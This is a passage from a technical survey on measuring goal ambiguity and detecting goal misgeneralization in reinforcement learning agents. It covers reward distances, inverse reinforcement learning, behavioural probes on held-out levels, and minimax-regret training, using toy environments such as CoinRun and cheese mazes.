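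*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error of a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements. The bound depends on the same two kinds of quantity: the model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the new behaviour departs from those data. Like the bounds for correlated proxies, it gives no guarantee for situations that never came up in training.

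An unweighted STARC distance can't rank training distributions by ambiguity. The fork shows this when it is treated as one environment with two starting states, one for each position of the coin. With a random $\pi$ and an ordinary Euclidean distance, the two goals are 1.41 apart on a scale from 0 to 2 for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, but the worst-case regret rises from 0.04 at $\alpha=0.02$ to 1 at $\alpha=0.5$. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their constants can differ between environments and changing $\alpha$ changes the environment. Weighting each transition by how often the base policy makes it in training solves the problem, and the distance becomes $2\sqrt{\alpha}$.

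In the fork, both distances add no information beyond $\alpha$. They would be more useful in environments where nobody can work out the best policy on each level, since EPIC requires only transitions and two reward functions. They would still depend on the base policy.

### Which of two close goals will the agent learn?

Like correlation, all of these distances are symmetric, so a small distance between two goals can't indicate which one the agent will learn. When the coin is always at the far right of a CoinRun level, for example, "go to the end" and "head for the big wall" are both about 0 away from the intended goal and from each other, so the distances can't indicate which of the three the agent will learn.

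The two cheese mazes are as much a problem for EPIC as for correlation. At $\alpha=0.01$, the EPIC distance is about 0.07 in both mazes, although agents misgeneralized in only one. Under a fixed random policy, the distance also stays the same no matter how many copies of the dish's grid the network receives.

Monster Gridworld is a harder case for EPIC. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering useless shields, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps. Suppose the proxy is the intended reward plus a small bonus for each shield. EPIC compares the two rewards step by step, and a shield earns the bonus whether or not any monsters are left. Longer episodes would change the distance only through how often the base policy picks up shields, which has little to do with whether shields are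 still useful, even though longer episodes stopped the misgeneralization. Nobody has computed the distance here. STARC might do better, because it takes the later consequences of an action into account.

The order of training can also matter. In the kind of multi-stage training that Brown and Young study, two agents could train on the same levels and rewards in different orders and end up with different goals. A distance computed over the pooled training levels would be the same for both.

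## How many goals remain consistent with the training levels?

Correlations and distances compare the intended goal with one proxy at a time. A designer can instead define a family of candidate goals and use tools from inverse reinforcement learning to determine how many are consistent with the training levels. In this approach, a hypothetical observer watches an ideal agent pursue the intended goal on those levels. The more reward functions that would explain the agent's behaviour, the more ambiguous the training.

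### Four rules in the fork

In the forked corridor, the candidate rules are "go to the coin", "go right", "go left" and "go away from the coin". If all four are equally likely at the start, the observer has $\log_2 4=2$ bits of uncertainty. When the coin is always on the right, the first two rules lead right and the other two lead left, so watching the agent turn right leaves two rules, or 1 bit. A single level with the coin on the left then eliminates "go right", leaving one rule and 0 bits.

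This count is as brittle as the definition of ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues use. Real agents can need far more than one level that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in Cheese in the Corner that still learned the proxy when 1% of levels distinguished the two goals.

### From a list of rules to a space of rewards

A list of four rules looks arbitrary, and most of the literature uses a continuous family instead. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, $R(s)=\mathbf w^\top\phi(s)$. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of weights that make the policy optimal:

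$$\mathrm{BEC}(\pi)=\{\mathbf w:\pi\text{ is optimal for }R(s)=\mathbf w^\top\phi(s)\}.$$

Each observed choice of action $a$ over action $b$ in state $s$ adds a constraint,

$$\mathbf w^\top\big(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)}-\mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\big)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu_\pi^{(s,a)}$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Geometrically, each constraint cuts the space of weights in two and discards one side.

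In the fork example, the coin has weight $w_c$ and the right-hand end has weight $w_r$, both between −1 and 1, so the family of rewards forms a square. When the coin is on the right, turning right earns $w_c+w_r$ and turning left earns nothing. If the agent turns right, then $w_c+w_r\ge0$, which leaves half of the square. If it also turns left when the coin is on the left, then $w_c\ge w_r$, which leaves a quarter of the square. The other three quarters correspond to the other three rules, so the list of four was complete for this family. More levels of either kind can't shrink the set further.

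The surviving set and the distinguishing fraction $\alpha$ can give different measures of ambiguity. For example, a Cheese in the Corner level where walls block only the corner counts towards $\alpha$, but it can't remove the corner goal from the set, because when the corner is unreachable, going to the cheese is optimal for that goal too.

### Choosing levels that shrink the set

Amin and Singh work with a separate reward for every state and combine observations from several environments. Write $\mathcal E$ for a collection of environments $E$, each with the optimal policy $\pi$ the observer saw there. The rewards consistent with all of them are

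$$K(\mathcal E)=\bigcap_{(E,\pi)\in\mathcal E}\big\{R:(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge0\ \text{ for every action }a\big\}.$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the return from each state. The inequality means that no change of action would lead anywhere better. Amin and Singh measure the size of the set by its probability under a chosen distribution $\mu$ over rewards:

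$$\mathrm{Vol}_\mu(K(\mathcal E))=\Pr_{R\sim\mu}[R\in K(\mathcal E)].$$

In the fork, with $\mu$ uniform over the square, this goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

The result that a few well-chosen environments can identify a reward assumes that the experimenter can connect states in any way. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble by binary search to find how much the state is worth.

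Amin and Singh propose a greedy method for someone who can only put up walls in a maze and so can't build such gambles. For each available maze, the method calculates the least that watching the agent there could shrink the set, then picks the maze where this minimum is largest. They prove that it needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to do nearly as well.

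Amin and Singh tested an approximate version in simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With a single maze, their best result still had an error of more than 5 in some square's reward. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 for the greedy choice and 0.97 for the better of two random methods, a level the greedy choice had reached after 16 mazes. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that these methods may have used up the information in the mazes their distributions typically produce. Domain randomization also samples from a fixed distribution, so it could run out of useful levels in the same way.

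### When a small volume misleads

Unlike the observer in those experiments, the designer of a training distribution knows the goal. The designer is like the teacher in Brown and Niekum's work, who knows the reward and looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that conveys it.

An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes, adds demonstrations until the volume of the surviving set is small. Brown and Niekum object that a small volume doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and that important uncertainty can remain even when the volume is 0. For example, if the fork has a coin at both ends and the agent goes left once and right once, both choices can be optimal only if $w_r=0$. The square then shrinks to a line, which has no area, but $w_c$ can still be positive or negative, so the observer doesn't know whether the agent seeks coins or avoids them.

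Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, lists the constraints that define the equivalence class of the teacher's policy instead of estimating volumes. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing constraints. They compared it with the volume method on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. With 10 million samples per volume estimate, the volume method stopped after 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and a learner taught with them chose wrongly in 18.6% of states. Set cover used 17.2 pairs on average and left errors in 0.7% of states. It took about a second, while the volume method took nearly three hours.

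A designer could use the same list of constraints to audit a training distribution. Each missing constraint describes a comparison that the agent never has to make in training, and the designer could add a level that requires it. However, the teaching method's guarantee covers learners that do inverse reinforcement learning, and a neural network trained by trial and error does not necessarily learn this way. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), which uses equivalence classes to choose demonstrations for people, likewise assumes that people learn roughly by inverse reinforcement learning.

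### From a set to a posterior

A softer measure gives each candidate a probability instead of keeping it or throwing it out. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and updates it to a posterior. It usually assumes a demonstrator who makes mistakes, choosing action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(c\,Q^*_R(s,a))$. Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking $a$, and a larger $c$ means fewer mistakes. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to several environments by multiplying the likelihoods:

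$$P(\mathcal D_{1:k}\mid R)=\prod_{i\le k}P(\tau_i\mid R,T_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the behaviour the observer saw in environment $T_i$.

Suppose the demonstrator in the fork always goes to the coin, and the observer starts with equal probabilities for the goals "coin" and "right". When the coin is on the right, the demonstrator's choice is equally likely under both goals, so the odds don't change. Each level with the coin on the left multiplies the odds in favour of "coin" by $e^c$. With $c=0.1$, the odds after $k$ such levels are $\exp(0.1k)$.

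| Levels with the coin on the left ($k$) | Probability of "right" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

The 20 exceptional levels in the original fork leave the proxy with a probability of 0.12 and an entropy of 0.53 bits, where the hard count gave 0. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a training run, and the choice of $c$ is arbitrary. A demonstrator with $c=0.1$ would pick the better branch only 52.5% of the time, so the observer learns very little from each level.

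Unlike the distinguishing fraction, this measure depends on the number of distinguishing levels. Twenty of them give the same entropy whether there are 1,000 levels in total or a million. This is consistent with a theorem from outside reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that a posterior concentrates around the true parameters as observations accumulate if, among other conditions, every rival differs from the truth on a set of inputs with positive probability. By the same reasoning, any distinguishing fraction above 0 would eventually be enough for an ideal observer in the fork to identify the intended goal.

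### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer the intended goal from the reward function that the designer wrote down. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, and that the written reward says little about anything else. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment,

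$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is the behaviour of a robot that follows the written reward, and $\beta$ is how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over $w^*$.

Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot should reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, so rewards that penalize lava fit it just as well as rewards that ignore it. In another version, two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in training, so the posterior can't favour either one, much as with "coin" and "right". On the test map, one sensor's readings for lava resemble those for the target, while the other's resemble those for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst reward among samples from the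 posterior, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Liu and colleagues take a similar precaution by training against a set of plausible rewards.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar as a precaution will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The precaution works only for an agent that plans with the posterior. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such posterior, so for that agent the entropy can measure the ambiguity but not reduce it.

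Inverse reward design also complicates the conclusion that the number of levels matters rather than the fraction. Suppose the designer writes "coin" and treats the whole distribution of forks as a single training environment. If the robot acts optimally for the written reward, the formula gives odds of $\exp(\beta\alpha)$ in favour of "coin" over "right". With $\beta=100$ and $\alpha=0.02$, the proxy "right" again has a probability of 0.12. But with the same $\beta$ and only 20 exceptional levels in a million, its probability stays at 0.50.

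The difference is how much evidence the training environment supplies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that, in one of their approximations, $\beta$ works like the number of demonstrations the robot acts as if it had received. If that number is fixed, only the fraction matters. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats these rewards as independent evidence, so the evidence grows with the number of environments. Which measure is better for trained networks is an empirical question. In the long Cheese on a Dish runs, misgeneralization faded while $\alpha$ stayed at 0.001, which favours a measure that grows with the number of levels.

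### Low entropy with the wrong candidates

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, reduce the uncertainty by asking the designer questions. In their example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalize them, because the assistant never picks one in training. Her written reward reveals only which flight is best. Asking her to choose between two rewards, one of which leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight, reveals the missing preference. The method picks the set of rewards $\tilde{\mathcal R}_t$ to ask about that has the highest expected information gain:

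$$\mathcal H[w\mid\tilde{\mathcal R}_t,\mathcal D_t]-\mathbb E_{P(r^*\mid\mathcal D_t)}\,\mathcal H[w\mid\tilde{\mathcal R}_t,r^*].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about Alice's answer $w$, given the earlier questions and answers $\mathcal D_t$. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true reward $r^*$, because Alice sometimes answers carelessly.

A reinforcement learning agent sees the rewards for its own poor choices, so it can sometimes distinguish goals that share the same optimal behaviour. In the three-room example from Skalse and colleagues, cleaning everything is best under both reward functions, but a robot that once cleans only the kitchen can tell from the reward it receives which function is in use. The set of goals consistent with optimal behaviour therefore overstates the ambiguity for a learner that makes full use of its rewards.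 This doesn't happen when the coin is always on the right, because the goals "coin" and "right" then give the same reward for every choice.

Mindermann and colleagues used simulated answers to track both the entropy of the posterior and the regret in 100 new environments. Questions chosen for information gain did clearly better than random ones. But when the true reward depended on combinations of features and the method assumed a simple weighted sum, the entropy was low while the regret was high. The posterior had concentrated on the best candidate in a family that didn't include the true reward.

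A designer measuring goal ambiguity knows the true reward and can include it in the list of candidate goals, so a goal missing from the list is more likely to be a rival. Suppose again that a lamp hangs over the coin in every level of the fork. If "go to the lamp" joins "coin" and "right" with an equal prior, the entropy after 20 exceptional levels is 1.28 bits instead of 0.53, and more levels with the lamp over the coin cannot bring it below 1 bit. If the list had ten goals like the lamp, each always in the same place as the coin, the minimum would be 3.5 bits. The entropy differs across these three cases even though the levels are the same, so entropies are comparable between training distributions only if they are scored with the same family of goals and the same prior.

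### Counting only the uncertainty that costs something

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that reducing entropy can waste effort on states that no optimal policy would ever visit. They measure the uncertainty by its cost instead. For a posterior $P$ and a set $\mathcal T$ of possible environments, they look for the environment in which even the best compromise policy does badly:

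$$\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\min_{\pi}\mathbb E_{R\sim P}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big],$$

where $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best possible return in $T$ under $R$. If the value is 0, acting on the average reward of the posterior is optimal in every environment in the set.

When the coin is always on the right in training, this quantity is 0.5 in the fork, because the worst environment is a level with the coin on the left, where the observer has an even chance of choosing wrongly. After 20 exceptional levels, it is 0.12. If $\mathcal T$ contains no level that separates the lamp from the coin, adding the lamp to the list can't raise it, so redundant candidates are no longer a problem. But the designer has to make sure that $\mathcal T$ covers deployment, and a lamp that moves only after deployment would still go unnoticed.

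Brown and Niekum's experiments also favour measuring possible loss over measuring entropy. In 100 random grids, they compared ways of choosing which state to ask a demonstrator about. Asking where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random, while asking where it risked the largest loss came close to their teaching benchmark. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses information gain to choose the starting state for a complete demonstration.

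### Does the posterior describe a neural network?

All these measures describe what an ideal observer should believe, and a network in training may respond to the same levels quite differently. With $c=0.1$ and equal priors, the roughly 15,600 distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner at $\alpha=0.01$ would put the odds against the corner at $e^{1560}$ to 1, yet the agents went there. A smaller $c$ doesn't solve the problem, because agents in Cheese on a Dish met about as many distinguishing levels and learned the intended goal. The same prior and the same $c$ would give the same posterior in both mazes, so the prior, $c$ or both must differ between them. So far, a designer can learn by how much only from the results of training.

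A prior that favours simple goals might be closer to what networks do. Elliott and colleagues' idealized learner has something like this prior, since it weighs regret against a complexity that depends on the network. But a posterior over goals, like the distances, doesn't account for the order of the training stages that Brown and Young study.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, come closest to testing whether reducing a network's own uncertainty prevents it from learning a proxy. Their reward model, a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, learns from comparisons between recorded behaviours. In three small grid tasks, a misleading cue accompanied the goal in 90% of training levels. In one task, for example, the goal was usually in the same place. Chen and colleagues then trained agents on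 the learned reward and measured the agents' true return over five seeds.

In the task with the usual goal position, choosing pairs of behaviours for information gain gave a return of 3.60, compared with 3.51 for standard training. Chen and colleagues' method, which combines information gain with a complete ranking of the behaviours, reached 7.21. In the other two tasks, the methods hardly differed. The scores depended mostly on how many of the five reward models learned the misleading cue. Choosing comparisons to reduce uncertainty was therefore not enough by itself, although five seeds are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

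The observer can also compute a posterior over a trained model's objective from its behaviour, which already reflects the model's inductive biases. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this for a language model trained to be less toxic. The posterior narrows over successive rounds of evidence, and the paper uses the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts where the inferred objective should not be trusted.

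## What can tests on held-out separating levels reveal?

An observer can infer the most about a trained agent's goal from distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour. A behavioural probe places the agent on these levels and records which goal its behaviour fits. The levels must be held out, meaning that the agent never trained on them.

A probe measures one agent, not the training distribution, because an agent trained on the same levels with another seed may learn a different goal. To learn about the distribution, a designer has to train many agents and probe each one. The share that fails estimates the misgeneralization rate per agent, which is one of the outcomes that the distinguishing fraction, the distances and the entropies would have to predict. This estimate is rough with few agents. If ten agents all pass, the true failure rate could still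 be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and more episodes with the same ten agents wouldn't narrow that range.

### Levels that force a choice

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates "reach the coin" from "move right", but it doesn't separate "move right" from "go to the wall", because an agent with either of those goals runs past the coin to the end of the level. To separate those two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

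The same experiment gave a reason to test behaviour instead of inferring a goal from the network. The CoinRun network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next action and a critic that estimates future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The critic had apparently learned "go to the wall" while the actor had learned "move right", so a prediction of behaviour based on the critic would have been wrong.

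In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Langosco and colleagues excluded episodes in which the agent could reach the gem only through the line, because touching the line would not then indicate a preference. With 102 independent episodes, the 95% interval is about 81% to 94%, so the agent clearly preferred the gem. It is less clear whether this counts as a failure, because the agent had trained to reach a yellow line and neither object was one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training reward determines what an agent should do when the coin moves, but here the designer has to decide which object is right. Brown and Young later used similar pairwise choices in 276 environments.

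The Keys and Chests test changes quantities instead of positions. In the version by Langosco and colleagues, training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were of no use. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. The return alone could not have distinguished this behavior from other causes of a low score, so someone had to watch the episodes to notice it.

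### Accidental success and plain incompetence

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so a probe needs a baseline for accidental success. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would catch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even the agents that had never seen a coin away from the end of the level misgeneralized less often than such a policy would. They may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or they may have differed from the baseline policy in how they jumped or how often they died. Hiding the coin from the trained agent, as Shah and colleagues did, removes the second explanation because the agent has the same skill in both conditions.

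The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Some of the test mazes in the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are unsolvable, so they take the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the most one can expect. Suppose an agent pursues the coin in a share $q$ of episodes and ignores it in the rest. If $b$ is the success rate of an agent that ignores the coin and $c$ that of one that always pursues it, the observed success rate $s$ gives

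$$q=\frac{s-b}{c-b}.$$

If $b$ is 59%, the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured for their CoinRun agent, and we assume $c$ is 95%, then an agent that collects 77% of the coins pursues the coin in only half of its episodes. The formula is a simplification, since an agent might instead be weakly attracted to the coin in every episode.

A low score on distinguishing levels can also mean that the agent has lost its way. The two checks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against this, return on non-distinguishing levels and proxy return on distinguishing ones, separate several explanations when combined with the intended return:

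| Intended return, non-distinguishing levels | Intended return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues this proxy |
| High | Low | Low | The agent pursues some other goal, or its skill fails on unfamiliar levels |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

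The rules of the game affect how clearly the two returns separate on distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse can't collect both rewards if they are in different places. In Cheese in the Corner, it can score well on both returns by passing through the corner on its way to the cheese, and a designer who looked only at the intended return might not notice the detour.

In Keys and Chests, the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so a drop in return between them isn't simply due to there being less reward to collect.

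An average over many levels doesn't show where an agent fails. An average of 0.5 could come from a mouse that finds the cheese half the time wherever the cheese is, or from one that always finds it in one half of the maze and never in the other. A map of success by cheese position, like the ones that revealed the blind spots in Cheese in the Corner, can tell these cases apart. But each of those maps covers one maze and the first of eight seeds, so the blind spots could be elsewhere in another maze or for another agent.

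### Is the agent pursuing any goal at all?

The third row of the table above is the hardest to interpret, because both returns on distinguishing levels are low and nobody knows what else the agent might be after. Langosco and colleagues adapt a test by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that checks for goal-directed behaviour without fixing the goal in advance. It compares two explanations of a policy's trajectory $\tau$. Under one, the policy is an "agent" that tries to earn some reward $R$. Under the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that maps observations to actions. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

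$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. By this definition, a policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories in the test environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible goal $R$ given the policy's trajectory $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

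Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were every accessible square, plus whichever square held the intended goal. The devices reacted only to what was directly ahead of them, which could be an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. Both the goal-directed policies and the devices sometimes moved at random. The researchers then constructed four types of trajectory. In the first, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal that is always in the same place. In the second, the goal has moved, but the policy still goes to the old place. In the third, the policy has memorized one route but starts elsewhere, and it moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches that route and can follow it. In the fourth, the policy goes straight to the goal wherever it is.

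| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal anywhere (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The test correctly identifies the wandering policy as the only one without a goal. It doesn't distinguish the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one, which is why the definition also includes the reward.

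These trajectories came from rules that the researchers wrote, not from trained networks, so the result is more a check on the definition than evidence about real agents. The result also depends on which goals and devices are listed. In the fork, a device that can see which side the coin is on has four possible rules, which match the four goals "coin", "right", "left" and "away from the coin". With equal priors and the same rate of random moves, the goal and device explanations give any record of turns the same probability. The test therefore can't determine whether an agent that always turns right wants to be at the right-hand end or just has a habit of turning right. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

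### Choosing a few informative probes

Testing on hundreds of random levels is inefficient because many of them repeat the same comparison. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how short a test can be if the tester chooses the questions. They count an agent with reward $R'$ as exactly aligned with a tester's reward $R$ if every policy optimal for $R'$ is also optimal for $R$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same condition to define a non-distinguishing level, so an agent that optimally pursues the proxy counts as aligned on such a level.

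Their method starts from the inequalities that describe which rewards are consistent with the tester's best policy, much as Brown and Niekum's teaching method does. Those inequalities also admit a reward of 0 everywhere, under which the agent might do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore make them strict. If $\mathbf w'$ holds the weights of the agent's reward, the agent passes when

$$\Delta\mathbf w'>0,$$

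where each row of $\Delta$ is the difference in expected features between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. In the fork, these are the observer's two constraints on the weights of the coin and the right-hand end, now in strict form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_c\\w_r\end{pmatrix}>0.$$

"Go right" has weights 0 and 1 and fails the second row, which comes from the levels with the coin on the left. A reward of 0 fails both rows. Weights of 1 and 0.5 pass, because an agent that values the right-hand end half as much as the coin still goes to the coin on every level of this fork. It might not in an environment where the coin is much further away. The test guarantees good behaviour only in the environment for which the tester computed the rows, but Brown and colleagues suggest combining the rows from a finite set of environments to cover them all.

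The guarantee requires the agent to be rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. The agent must also reveal more than its actions, which can be its reward weights, its rewards in particular states, its estimates of future reward, or which of two trajectories it prefers. In one example, an agent on an island gains 50 for reaching a green square, loses 1 on each white square and loses 50 on each water square. Two preference questions are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions. One checks that it prefers finishing at the green square to visiting more white ones, and the other checks that it prefers white squares to water.

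Most trained game agents can't answer such questions. Their critic does estimate future reward, but the CoinRun critic and actor had learned different proxies, so a satisfactory critic wouldn't guarantee satisfactory behaviour. The remaining option is to place the agent in a state and observe what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, since an agent that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time. How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of agent. An agent that turns at random in the fork has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 levels. But if an agent goes the wrong way on only 1% of left-coin levels, testers need about 300 of those levels for a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once.

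Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states for action tests on random grids. The most accurate adapts Brown and Niekum's set-cover method and tests the agent along the trajectories that would best teach the reward. A shorter test, which uses only the states that produce the non-redundant rows of $\Delta$, passed more misaligned agents. Testing every state where the choice of action matters a lot to the tester took many more questions, most of them redundant. All three tests are designed to pass aligned agents.

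They also studied a simulated driving task in which the tester can't write down a reward and answers preference questions instead. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

A final theorem covers many environments at once, which is closer to the problem of goal misgeneralization. If the tester can build any environment, two are enough to verify approximate alignment in all environments with the same states and rewards, however actions move the agent between states. In both, the agent can stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, as in Amin and Singh's method. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and the tester will accept an error of 0.05. In the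 first environment the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and an aligned agent should stay. In the second the chance is 65%, and it should gamble. An agent that does both values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. Amin and Singh needed more environments because they had to find an unknown value, whereas the tester here only has to check a known one. Two environments can still require many observations, because the tester has to see the agent's choice in every state of both.

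Rationality is a strong assumption for a trained network. It lets the tester extrapolate from a few choices to all the others, but goal misgeneralization puts that extrapolation in doubt. Within a single maze, the mice with blind spots went to the cheese in most positions and ignored it in others. A test with a dozen cheese positions could easily miss every blind spot. Chosen probes are good at separating goals that an agent pursues consistently, but finding inconsistencies takes many levels.

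### What a pass leaves open

A probe separates only the goals that its designer thought to separate. Langosco and colleagues built the permeable wall because they had already noticed that "go to the wall" fit the evidence. In the fork with a lamp over every coin, an agent that goes to the lamp gets a perfect score if the probe levels also have a lamp over every coin. Value alignment verification has the same gap. It assumes that the agent and the tester share the same features, but the tester's features don't include the lamp, and the agent's answers wouldn't reveal this mismatch.

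A failure is more informative than a pass, because one clear failure shows that the agent doesn't reliably pursue the intended goal. But it may still be unclear which proxy the agent pursues instead. High proxy return in Cheese in the Corner is consistent with both "go to the corner" and "go up and left until something blocks the way", if both lead to the same square in the test mazes.

If a designer responds to a failure by adding separating levels to training, this may well fix the agent, but levels of that kind can no longer serve as held-out evidence. Langosco and colleagues kept test levels out of training in all their maze and CoinRun experiments except the sweep over how often the coin moved. In that sweep, and in the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues with $\alpha$ above 0, the agent had already trained on levels of the same kind as the test levels. Success on newly generated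 levels of that kind still shows that the agent didn't merely memorize the old ones, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent would respond to a change that training never included.

It helps to hold back a whole kind of level, not just individual levels. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin in the last fifth of the level and tested them with the coin anywhere, so the test used new coin positions as well as new levels. Adding those positions to training would raise $\alpha$ for "get the coin only if it is near the end", and the designer would then need a different change for the next test. If an agent still has the wrong goal after several rounds of this, that goal is probably one that none of the probes can separate from the right one.

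## How can ambiguity be measured when the proxies are unknown?

A designer has to name a proxy before comparing it with the intended goal, and has to think of a level that would expose the proxy before probing the agent's behaviour there. When the proxies are unknown, the designer needs another way to find situations where training did not determine how the agent should behave. Researchers have searched for levels on which the agent does badly, retrained agents with different seeds to see whether they disagree, and deliberately trained models to disagree. Most of this work aimed to prevent or explain failures, so the methods need some adaptation to measure ambiguity.

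### Searching for the worst levels

An agent that has learned a proxy has high regret wherever pursuing the proxy costs it intended reward, whatever the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exploit this by replacing the fixed training distribution with an adversary, an algorithm that looks for levels on which the current agent's regret is highest. Training then aims for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. This objective is minimax expected regret:

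$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ over the level distribution $\Lambda$, and the adversary may choose any distribution over the available levels. In the forked corridor, an agent that always goes right has an average regret of 0.02 on the original training distribution. The adversary would pick only levels with the coin on the left, where the agent's regret is 1. It could do this even if such levels almost never appeared in the original distribution.

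Theorem 2 states that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment. The proof is short. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. Therefore

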